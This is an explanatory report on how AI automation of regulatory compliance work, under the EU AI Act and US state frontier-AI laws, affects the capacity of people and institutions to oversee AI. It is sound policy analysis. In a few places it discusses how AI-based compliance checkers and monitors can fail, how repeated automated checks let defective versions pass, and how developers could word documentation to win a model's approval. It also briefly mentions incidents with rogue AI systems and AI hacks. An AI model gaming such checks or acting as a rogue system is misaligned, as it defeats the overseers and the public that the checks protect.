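# Automating compliance work and what it does to the capacity for AI oversight

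## What compliance work is and what oversight depends on

Regulatory compliance means keeping an organisation within the rules that apply to it. Banks must report suspicious payments, drug makers must record side effects, and listed companies must publish their accounts. In this report, compliance work is whatever an organisation does to learn what the rules require, to meet them, and to show outsiders that it has met them, for example by keeping records. Automated compliance is compliance work done mostly by AI systems, with little human labour per task.

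Oversight capacity is the ability of people and institutions to find out what an organisation is doing, judge it and make it change. It depends on compliance work because overseers seldom watch a company directly and mostly read what its compliance staff have produced. Changing how firms produce those records therefore changes what inspectors, auditors and judges have to work with, which may or may not help them. This matters most for companies that develop advanced AI, since they can automate their compliance work with the same systems that the rules cover.

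### One obligation, step by step

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classes many uses of AI in employment, such as software for ranking job applicants, as "high-risk", a legal category for uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider of such a system (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) must write technical documentation for it. The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires this documentation to be ready before the first sale and kept up to date. It must also be clear enough for national authorities and "notified bodies", which are independent organisations officially authorised to certify products, to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

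The work begins with interpretation, because the European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists what the file must contain "as applicable", and someone has to decide what applies. One item is the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the firm intends it to be used. A compliance officer who thinks of sex and age will commission different tests from one who adds disability and native language. Technical standards would normally settle much of this, but they are late, as the Council of the EU acknowledged in a July 2026 amendment to the Act. Where no official standard exists, the firm must describe in detail the solutions it chose.

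Next the firm turns its reading of the rule into procedures. Article 17 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to have written policies and instructions that cover testing, data management, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers and staff. At the applicant-ranking firm, a procedure might bar engineers from releasing a new version until the test team has run it on a fixed set of CVs and a named manager has read the results.

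As evidence, the file must also record where the training data came from, how people labelled it and what trade-offs the designers made. It must include test logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The signature makes a person answerable for the report, whoever or whatever drafted it. Article 9 also requires the firm to test against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand, which stops it from choosing the thresholds after seeing the results.

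Monitoring starts once customers use the product. The system must be able to log events automatically, and the provider has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The provider also has to update the documentation as the product changes, since a file from January no longer describes a model retrained in May.

The firm reports at fixed times and when something goes wrong. Before the sale, it issues a declaration that the system conforms to the Act. If it later learns that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must investigate the causes immediately and inform the authorities.

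Last, the firm answers questions from authorities. An authority that makes a reasoned request is entitled to the logs and to the documentation, in a language it can easily understand. The firm must keep the documentation available for ten years after the system goes on the market. By then the engineers who built the product may well have left, leaving the documentation as the main source of information about it.

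A mistake in an early step carries into the later ones, so the file as a whole can be inadequate even when every document after the first is accurate. Suppose the compliance officer left out disability at the start. The procedures then include no test for it, the evidence contains no result for it, and the final report accurately lists the tests that the firm ran.

### The AI rules now in force and on the way

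The duty in this example does not bind anyone yet. The AI Act applies in stages, and the July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the high-risk stage. According to the National Law Review, the delay is sixteen months for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and credit assessment. The EU dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the starting dates of the American state laws come from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

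| Date | Place | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots |
| January 2026 | California | SB 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Enforcement of the general-purpose model duties; transparency rules |
| 1 January 2027 | New York | RAISE Act |
| 2027 | Illinois | SB 315 |
| 2 December 2027 | EU | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
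| 2 August 2028 | EU | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The state laws are narrower than the European one and target the developers of the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to LexBlog, California and New York use the same two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" one also has annual revenue above $500 million.

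New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk summarizes the act as requiring developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the amount of compliance work may grow without a new statute. That office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

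AI safety rules are still unsettled. In September 2026, amid alarm over incidents with rogue AI systems, California's governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) covers the next steps on mandatory safety standards, which followed in November. There is also some pressure in the opposite direction from Washington, where a draft bill would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

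### The chain of checkers

At least in principle, several groups of people handle a compliance file. First, the firm's compliance staff write the procedures and check that engineers follow them, relying on the logs and on what the engineers tell them. Internal auditors then test whether the compliance department is doing its job, usually by checking a sample of its files. They are also employees, but they normally report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine.

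External auditors and certifiers provide assurance, which means a check by a party other than the organisation being examined. That organisation usually pays for the check. The auditors and certifiers start from its documents, often consider internal audit's findings, and run some tests of their own. Regulators read certificates and reports, and can demand more information. Courts see what regulators and litigants present, with expert witnesses to explain it. The public, including journalists and independent researchers, sees what companies and authorities publish and occasionally what insiders leak.

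*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of AI as part of a similarly layered system, which runs from staff and management up to regulators and government. It argues that effective oversight often has to be spread across people and organisations, with clear duties for each.

For the applicant-ranking software, though, the chain lacks an outside assessor. The artificialintelligenceact.eu text of *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", without a notified body, for every stand-alone high-risk category except biometrics. Under *Annex VI* on the same site, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own documentation and confirms that its development process matches that documentation. These checks may be careful, but they are not assurance, and the first outsider to study the file could be a public authority, which would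 see it only on request.

The European Commission's text of *Article 74* grants market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, within the limits of what their tasks require. They can get source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have either exhausted the tests and audits they can base on the firm's data and documents or found them insufficient. A regulator thus begins with the firm's account of itself. This matters for the whole chain of checks, because a second checker who reads only what the first one read can catch errors of reasoning but not a fact that the file omits.

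The public has the least access to the evidence, and the law can restrict that access. Incident reports under the RAISE Act are exempt from New York's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). New Yorkers will have to trust state officials to read those reports well.

### Five parts of oversight capacity

This report divides what a checker needs to do the job into five things that can vary separately: information, skill, independence, time and power to act. Other classifications differ but overlap heavily with this one. Gaube and colleagues, for instance, count knowledge and skills among the human factors in oversight, and available time among the organisational ones. They hold that an overseer can intervene only with both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to carry it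 out. The AI Act comes close to part of the list when it generally requires two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

Information is access to the facts about what an organisation is doing, such as the training data that Article 74 opens to European authorities. The scope of a law can keep information from overseers as easily as concealment can. For example, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that an OpenAI case which alarmed legislators fell entirely outside SB 53.

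Inspectors need the facts, but they also need skill, which is the ability to judge what the facts mean. Suppose the applicant-ranking tool handles 1,000 applications, 50 of them from disabled people, and misjudges 40 of those 50 but only 10 of the other 950. Its overall accuracy is 95%, and an inspector without statistical training may read that figure and move on. Given the same file, an inspector with some training will ask for the figures by group and find that the error rate for disabled applicants is 80%.

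Independence is the freedom to reach an unwelcome conclusion and report it without suffering for it. The employee who carries out an Annex VI self-check has excellent information and probably more skill than any outsider, but works for a company that has a product to ship.

Time means enough working hours to do the check before the decision is made. An inspector who has a month to check forty files can spend half a working day on each. The RAISE Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, so the state learns of it sooner, but this doesn't give the official who must read the report any more time.

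Power to act is the authority and the means to make an organisation change. Developers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act from August 2025, but enforcement began only in August 2026. In the year between, officials could ask and persuade but not compel. Penalties can also be too small to matter. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company in the law's upper tier, the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Gaube and colleagues warn that when only the power to act is missing, overseers are responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, and everyone else believes that a human is in control.

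Automation can strengthen some parts of oversight capacity while weakening others. Software that reads every log overnight gives a regulator more information and saves its staff time. But if the developer it supervises supplied the software, the regulator loses some independence.

### From fixed rules to agents

Firms automated some of this work long before language models. Regulated firms use regtech, short for regulatory technology, to comply with rules, and regulators use suptech to supervise those firms. The word regtech spread in the 2010s, when banks had paid more than $200 billion in fines after the 2008 financial crisis and wanted cheaper ways to comply.

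Early monitoring software applied fixed rules, such as flagging every cash deposit above $10,000. Anyone could read the rule and see why it had flagged a deposit, but a money launderer who knew the rule could deposit $9,900. Machine learning replaced some of those rules with models that learn from past cases and score each transaction for risk. These models can detect patterns that nobody had written down, but it is harder to explain why they flagged a given customer. Both kinds of tool were used mainly for monitoring. Language models work on text, so they can also do tasks that software had largely left to people, such as reading a regulation, drafting a procedure, writing a section of the technical file or answering an authority's letter. Agents, which are language models that can operate other software over many steps, can carry out a series of these tasks. In the applicant-ranking firm,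 an agent could collect the logs, run the tests, fill in the Annex IV file and note what is missing, and the manager who signs the test report might be the first person to read it.

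## Which compliance tasks AI can now do, and how well

An agent that assembles a whole Annex IV file has to do several kinds of work, and AI is much better at some than at others. The table sorts compliance tasks by what limits their automation, using the applicant-ranking firm as the main example.

| Kind of task | Example | What limits automation |
|---|---|---|
| Text work | Answering a question about the AI Act, drafting a procedure | Legal errors and omissions in fluent prose |
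| Continuous monitoring | Checking logs or conversations against fixed rules | Missed violations and false alarms |
| Technical testing | Running the accuracy tests on each new version | Access to the running system, and the choice of tests |
| Judgement on vague standards | Deciding whether training data is "sufficiently representative" | Experts disagree about the right answer |
| Tasks that need people or time | Board scrutiny, consultation, a waiting period | The rule exists to involve a person or to cause a delay |

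Most obligations mix these kinds of work. For instance, choosing the test thresholds that Article 9 requires takes judgement, but a script can run the tests.

### Answering questions about the law

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 110 open-ended questions about the AI Act. Five were specialist tools whose developers had accepted an invitation from regenold, the regulatory-services firm that ran the test. The other three were general-purpose models with web search or retrieval (software that finds relevant passages and gives them to the model). Experts wrote up to five criteria for each answer. A language model marked the answers, and a human who reviewed 50 of its marks agreed with all of them.

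Specialist tools do not necessarily give better legal answers than general-purpose systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval met every criterion on 89% of the questions and took about seven seconds per answer. The most accurate specialist tool did so on 90% of the questions and the least accurate on 63%. Only two of the five specialist tools beat all three general-purpose systems on the overall score, mainly because their answers were briefer and cited the Act more selectively.

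One of the hardest questions concerned a contractor that licensed an AI system from a vendor, adapted and rebranded it, and uses it to run a region's gas supply. In 39 of 48 gradings, the answer was incomplete. For example, the tool with the best overall score listed the contractor's duties as a provider but left out its duties as a deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A firm that relied on this answer would write procedures for only some of its duties.

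Some answers that were marked wrong may have been correct. The systems most often failed a question about whether an AI system that only structures or deduplicates information for a listed high-risk use is itself high-risk. Only a clear "no" passed, and "not necessarily" was marked wrong. But under Article 6 of the Act, any listed system that profiles people is high-risk, so "not necessarily" is arguably more accurate. Virgolin and colleagues concede that the criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference. Their answers are also based on the law as of 1 May 2026, before the July amendment, so a tool that matches them on deadlines could now be wrong.

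### Invented citations

Lawyers have dealt for longer with a cruder mistake, hallucination. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The tools in that study predate today's models, and the number of invented citations reaching the courts now seems to be falling.

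Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that find or imply that someone relied on hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases as of late November. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by then. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem.

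The latest figures will probably rise. The quarterly counts add up to 1,390, which would leave 944 cases from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December 2025. If all these figures cover the same database, Charlotin has since added more than 200 older cases and may do the same for the recent quarters.

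The database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI and got right. Many entries involve people who represented themselves, but some involve trained lawyers. In *Payne v. State*, Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in a case with fabricated citations, and Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI. Invented cases are easy to catch by looking them up, but Charlotin also records filings that misrepresent real cases, which someone can catch only by reading the case.

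### Finding gaps in a firm's compliance

Many compliance officers begin with a questionnaire about what their company does, then work out what is missing. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) automates the second step with two agents. They take a completed questionnaire and a short profile of the AI system, and draw on a list of 20 types of gap under the AI Act.

The first agent looks for gaps as follows.

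1. It applies fixed rules to each answer and the evidence note beside it. Certain phrases show that a control exists and rule out a gap, unless the note also contains a word such as "roadmap" or "partially". Other phrases show that a control is absent. If a firm reports that it evaluates accuracy but the note mentions "no production monitoring", the agent records a monitoring gap. For logs, it simply compares the stated retention period with the Act's six-month minimum.
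2. If no rule applies and the answer is ambiguous, a language model picks a gap type from the list.
3. The model then reads all the answers together and deletes any gap that another answer clearly refutes.

The second agent takes each gap and ranks possible fixes from a catalogue, using the formula

$$\text{score} = 0.55 \times \text{text match} + 0.25 \times \text{system fit} - 0.20 \times \text{effort}$$

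Text match measures how much the wording of a fix overlaps with the terms associated with the gap. System fit is highest when the fix was written for the same type of AI. Effort is 0 for easy fixes, 0.1 for medium ones and 0.3 for hard ones. The effort term can change a score by at most 0.06, always in favour of easier fixes. Since updating a document counts as low effort and retraining a model as high effort, the formula slightly favours updating documents over changing the product. A language model then adapts the five highest-scoring fixes to the firm's circumstances.

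Driouich and colleagues tested the system on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. Based on the published scores, the system found 32 of the 37 gaps and made eight false reports. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model given the same list of gap types and a few examples, found 24 and made 29 false reports. Fixed rules settled the 68% of cases with clear evidence, and the language model handled the ambiguous 32%. The researchers report that the rules were perfectly accurate. However, the test was small, and nobody measured how well the two experts agreed.

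Of the top five fixes suggested for each gap, 87% were relevant, but they covered only 28% of the actions that experts had listed. These percentages imply that the experts listed roughly fifteen actions per gap, so five suggestions could cover at most about a third of them.

In *CTRAG*, Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) tried a related method on real documents inside one of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms. Their software had to answer 240 control questions, such as whether staff have assigned roles in a security incident, using 45 company documents. At first the models flagged very few failures. Even after the team added worked examples, GPT-4 caught only 55% of the controls that human analysts had marked as non-compliant, and it labelled many of the rest "no evidence".

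The team then counted "no evidence" as a failure. The share of failures caught rose to 85%, while 28% of the software's failure verdicts were wrong. Part of the improvement comes from the new definition, since confusing "no evidence" with a failure no longer counted as a mistake. The rule is sensible where a company has to prove its compliance, but staff must then look for existing documents that the software failed to retrieve.

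Both systems depend on what the company has written about itself. *ComplianceAtlas* accepts "not applicable" on a fairness question if the note states that the AI system uses no demographic data. But an applicant-ranking tool can disadvantage disabled people without any such data, for instance by marking down applicants with gaps in employment. The questionnaire would miss this problem, and only a test of the product would find it.

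### Judging compliance with vague standards

Many requirements can't be reduced to simple rules, as Roman and colleagues note. One reason is that legislators deliberately leave some of them vague to fit unforeseen cases. A language model can still give an opinion on such requirements. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether those opinions resemble lawyers' opinions, using technical documentation written by a model because almost no real documentation is public.

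GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, described fictional AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including hiring, exam proctoring and credit scoring. For each pairing of a system with one of five AI Act articles, the model planned whether and how the system would break the article, then wrote a matching excerpt of documentation. The articles cover risk management, data, logging, human oversight, and accuracy and security. A third of the 120 excerpts were steered towards compliance and the rest towards violations.

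Six people with legal training, ranging from law students to qualified lawyers, labelled the excerpts. Three of them scored each excerpt for the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, and the median rating was 4 out of 5. Their agreement on compliance was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One credit-scoring excerpt received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from one annotator who was consistently harsh and another who was consistently lenient.

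Ten models then scored the same excerpts, and Marino and colleagues compared each score with the median of the three experts. Their main measure was quadratically weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, E_{ij}}$$

Here O is the share of excerpts to which the model gave score *i* and the experts' median was *j*, and E is the share expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Because the formula squares the differences, a miss by four points counts sixteen times as much as a miss by one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.863, and came within one point of the experts' median on all but seven excerpts. GPT-5 scored 0.849.

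The weakest model, OpenAI's o3 mini, scored 0.624. It was more lenient than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and stricter on only 2%. For an overseer, this leniency matters more than the average score because a lenient checker lets violations through. When the researchers told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but scored worse on the other measures.

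The figures 0.863 and 0.651 don't show that the model judges compliance better than lawyers do, because they are different statistics. A median smooths out the quirks of individual experts, so it is easier to agree with the median than with any one of them. A fair comparison would also score each expert against the median of the others.

The result does show that, with the facts given and a single article to apply, a model from 2025 could come close to the typical verdict of a small legal panel. Today's models are stronger and would probably come closer. But closer agreement wouldn't show that the panel was right, and no court had yet interpreted the Act when the researchers wrote. The documents also describe no real product, so the test leaves out a large part of an assessor's job, which is checking whether the product contradicts them. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could word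 their documentation to get a favourable verdict from a model. Their benchmark therefore measures the skill that oversight requires, but not whether the overseer has the necessary information.

### Monitoring conduct and testing products

Monitoring needs less legal judgement per case, but there are far more cases. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle customers in regulated industries, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether an agent had followed the rules in 120 records of its work. A human expert upheld 83 of the model's 87 failure verdicts. The expert also found failures in ten of the 33 records the model passed, so almost a third of its passes were wrong. The developers had used the same 120 records to refine the model's instructions, so the results may look better than they would on new cases.

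Even a model with good error rates can raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. In this sample, the model caught 83 of 93 real failures (89%) and wrongly failed 4 of 27 acceptable records (15%). Suppose a bank used a model with the same rates to check 1,000 conversations, ten of which broke a rule. The model would catch about nine of the ten and raise about 147 false alarms. Staff would have about 156 conversations to read instead of 1,000, but only about one in 17 would contain a violation.

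Technical testing is easier to automate once someone has chosen the tests. An agent can run the same tests on every version of a product, including versions that a human team would not have time to test. But the agent needs access to the product, because most gaps in robustness and human oversight show up only when a system is being tested or used, according to Driouich and colleagues.

### Computational compliance

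In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) propose combining checking and repair in one automatic loop. An algorithm called the Inspector regularly checks an AI system against the law. If it finds a violation, it sends a diagnosis to another algorithm, the Mechanic, which might filter the training data or retrain the model. The loop repeats until the Inspector finds no violations. If that never happens, the overall program could pause the AI system.

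Marino and Lane believe developers will have little choice but to adopt something like this. Rules on AI cover training data, testing and logging in detail, while AI systems are becoming too large and complex for human experts to assess in a reasonable time. The systems also change so often that a manual assessment may be out of date as soon as it is finished. This argument assumes that the law must keep pace with these changes. A legislature could instead make developers hold back important updates until someone has assessed them, which would be slower but would allow humans to do the assessments.

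The proposal is a blueprint, and Marino and Lane acknowledge its gaps. The Inspector would need complete, current and verified information, but there is no settled way to verify facts about a supplier's data or model without direct access to them. The Mechanic would need a tool for every kind of violation, and some of those tools do not exist yet. Marino and Lane add that the value of the whole approach is in doubt if compliance has real grey areas.

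Repeating the check until a version passes also makes it more likely that a defective one gets through. Suppose the Inspector wrongly passes one defective version in ten, and the Mechanic makes ten attempts that all fail to fix the defect. If the Inspector's errors are independent, the chance that at least one defective version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Marino and Lane suggest that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector while the developer keeps the Mechanic. This would make the check more independent, but someone would still have to limit the number of attempts or look at the failed ones.

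### Tasks that need a person or a delay

Automation would defeat the purpose of some duties. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, so a firm that gives this role to another AI system fails to meet the requirement. A board that must scrutinise a risk report can ask an AI for a summary or a list of awkward questions, but the directors still have to form a view and be accountable for it.

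The EU's data protection law requires companies, where appropriate, to seek the views of the people whose data they intend to process in risky ways. AI can sort thousands of replies to such a consultation in an afternoon. If a company also used AI to simulate the replies, it would learn what a model predicts people think, but it would not have consulted them.

Waiting periods are hard to automate for another reason. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must usually notify the authorities and then wait 30 days before closing the deal, so that officials can investigate. Software can prepare the notification faster, but shortening the wait would leave officials less time.

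These tasks will make up a growing share of compliance costs as the rest get cheaper. Suppose a risk assessment takes 40 hours of drafting and testing and five hours of board discussion. If AI cuts the 40 hours to two, the discussion's share of the hours rises from 11% to 71%. Managers who want further savings will then look for them in the discussion.

### How much firms use AI, and how much they rely on it

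Finance has some of the best official figures on AI adoption. The newest are in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in the industry. Adoption among UK financial firms was 86%, up from about 75% in the 2024 survey, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*.

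These percentages depend heavily on which firms respond. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites another official survey, from early 2025, in which only 21% of financial and real estate firms had adopted AI. Larger firms adopt it at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. The Bank's survey was voluntary (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), and only about 100 firms completed it. Figures from software vendors deserve even less weight because vendors have a product to sell.

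Firms can also use AI without relying on it. According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey from 凤凰网, some 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. The survey covers AI of every kind in finance, so these figures don't show how much compliance work the agents do. Low autonomy doesn't prove low reliance either, because an agent may need a human's approval for every step and the human may approve everything without reading it.

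The firms' reliance on others is clearest with outside suppliers, which provide 53% of the AI systems the firms consider most important. Only 24% of the firms reported a deep understanding of these systems, and 81% depended mainly on the vendors' assurances about safety. When a firm that depends on these assurances tells a regulator that its AI is under control, it is partly repeating what the vendor told it.

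## The case that cheaper compliance makes stronger rules possible

Critics of a new rule often begin with the cost of complying with it. If AI can do most of the work of preparing an Annex IV file, that cost should fall, and some legal scholars think legislators could then require more of companies.

1. AI will soon be able to do most compliance work.
2. Complying with rules will therefore become much cheaper.
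3. The cost of compliance is one of the main objections to strict or early rules.
4. So stricter or earlier rules will become affordable, for small firms as well as large ones.

A rule that is cheap to follow can still be a bad rule. The argument is only that one common reason for rejecting rules, the cost of compliance, is getting weaker.

### Close to free, or merely cheaper

In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, predicts that AI will bring compliance costs so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most rules as imposing no compliance burden. Ohm argues that compliance is mostly legal work of the simpler kind. Some American law schools teach it in one-year degrees to students who don't need to pass the bar exam. If AI is taking over some of what lawyers do, it should take over even more of what compliance staff do. Small firms would benefit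 because cheap consultancies would sell them the same automated service that large firms build for themselves.

Ohm goes through the AI Act and concludes that AI can automate every burdensome obligation in it "partially or entirely". A model can summarise the Act, describe the training data, write the instructions for use and even make training videos for staff. But the qualifier "partially" is important, because Ohm accepts that cybersecurity still needs human experts and that a model can't fix vague drafting. Most of the examples also concern producing a document, which doesn't ensure that its contents are right.

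Ohm argues that readers who think AI is too unreliable for this work should want strict regulation of AI all the more, because if it can't manage even routine compliance, its errors will do harm elsewhere. That may be a good argument for regulating AI, but it concedes the point about cost. If the sceptics are right, AI won't make compliance cheaper, so the rules would be needed and would still be expensive.

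Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, two lawyers who usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, make a more cautious version of the argument in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Their claim, which they call "fairly modest," is that AI progress will reduce compliance costs in some cases. They expect the costs that remain after automation to be larger than Ohm does. They also think Ohm largely passes over timing, since a forecast that compliance will one day be free doesn't help a legislator decide whether to impose an expensive rule this year.

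Past forecasts of compliance costs have sometimes been too high. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era rule on power stations, whose estimated costs fell well below the first projections as renewable energy got cheaper. They still think it is risky to impose a burden now in the hope that technology will lift it later. In a shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), they add that a premature rule could slow the AI progress that would have made compliance cheap.

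O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that an average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation, so even free compliance would help such a firm only modestly. The burden is heavier in some industries and for firms of some sizes. Banks and other financial firms in the United States and Canada spend an estimated $61 billion on compliance with financial crime rules. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast conversation (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Frazier pointed out that a start-up with average spending of about $55,000 a month might pay outside lawyers $5,000, or 9% of that amount, to update a privacy policy.

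### Costs that automation leaves in place

Ohm's prediction is less bold than it sounds, because it covers only part of what a rule costs. Ohm uses "compliance burden" to mean paperwork and office work, including the kind that takes judgement, but not the changes in conduct or design that the rule is meant to bring about. If a city bans facial recognition, for example, the compliance burden excludes what its police spend on dismantling their systems and finding other ways to investigate. O'Keefe and Frazier use the broader definition common in economics, which covers both administrative costs, such as producing documents, and substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product. Ohm's "close to zero" and their "lower in some cases" therefore differ partly because they refer to different sets of costs.

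Suppose a rule costs the applicant-ranking firm $100,000 in documentation and $400,000 in retraining its model and losing customers who preferred the old one. If AI cuts the documentation cost by 95%, the total falls 19%, from $500,000 to $405,000, so the firm's managers will still be right to call the rule expensive.

AI may reduce some substantive costs too. O'Keefe and Frazier expect it to help with security, training models to behave safely, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). But it can't do much to lower the cost of physical requirements or of a rule that forbids a profitable product. Their example of a costly regime is nuclear power, where quality requirements add an estimated 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel. An AI system could keep the quality records for that steel, but someone still has to make and test it.

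The third premise is that cost is a main objection to rules, and it is a common one. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart 2025) uses four language models to estimate that one bill on automated decisions would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, argues that compliance costs from fragmented or overly prescriptive rules keep smaller firms out of the market. But Rinehart also doubts that mandatory human oversight improves decisions, and cheaper paperwork would not address that objection.

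Alan Rozenshtein, who hosted the podcast conversation, made a similar point to the two lawyers. He said paperwork costs are almost negligible for the largest technology companies, so they probably object mainly to what the rules make them do. O'Keefe welcomed this. If automation removes the administrative costs, he said, people can have the debate they should be having, about whether the safety gained is worth the profits lost.

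That reply is fair, but it weakens the political argument, because the large developers in the upper tier of New York's RAISE Act can already afford its filings. Making the filings free would take away an argument they hardly need. The premise works better for rules that reach thousands of ordinary firms, such as the AI Act's requirements for hiring software.

In O'Keefe and Frazier's account, automation lets a legislature get the same level of safety for less money, or more safety for the same money. If legislators choose stricter rules, as the argument would support, firms' total spending on compliance may not fall at all. Companies that support automation because they expect lower bills therefore can't get everything they hope for if campaigners who expect tougher rules do too.

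### Rules that wait for the tools

O'Keefe and Frazier address the problem of timing with the automatability trigger, a clause under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply and accurately enough. They present it as a compromise in which supporters of AI regulation agree to wait and opponents agree in advance to accept it when the technology is ready. Some laws already take effect only after a specified event, through what are called sunrise clauses. Frazier mentions privacy rules that start only once the state has set up and staffed an agency to enforce them.

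The paper's example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain dangerous AI models without authorisation. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that give substantial help to an untrained person trying to engineer a pathogen. "Substantial" means raising the chance of success by 50%, or cutting the cost by 50%, compared with having only the internet. Assessing whether a model gives that much help currently relies heavily on human experts, whom large developers can afford more easily than small ones.

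The bill would therefore start one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system exists that

- can tell whether a model is covered,
- wrongly flags no more than 1% of the models that are not covered and misses no more than 1% of those that are,
- is available to every affected firm on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model, and
- produces a summary that a person can easily review.

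All the numbers are placeholders, but they help show what such a clause would do. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are covered, and a tool just meets the limits. It correctly flags 99% of the 20, or about 20 models, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980, or about 10. A third of the 30 flagged models are therefore false alarms, but experts who examine only the flagged models have 30 to study instead of 1,000. The tool would probably catch all 20 covered models, but it has an 18% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰), and missing even one model that helps people make pathogens may be unacceptable.

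Checking that a tool meets the limits would be harder than this arithmetic suggests. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of covered models, the Secretary would need to see it catch about 300 of them in a row, but only 20 exist in this example. Officials could build test models, but they would need hundreds of dangerous systems, or harmless imitations that may not behave like the real ones. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the cost part of a trigger to be difficult to measure. For rare and serious risks, accuracy looks harder still to measure, and a conscientious official might never be able to sign the determination.

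O'Keefe and Frazier admit that their sample text doesn't require the Secretary to decide, so an administration hostile to regulation could delay the rule well beyond what the legislature intended. They say drafters could add that requirement. In the podcast, Frazier also suggested a backstop date, after which the rule would apply whether or not the tools were available.

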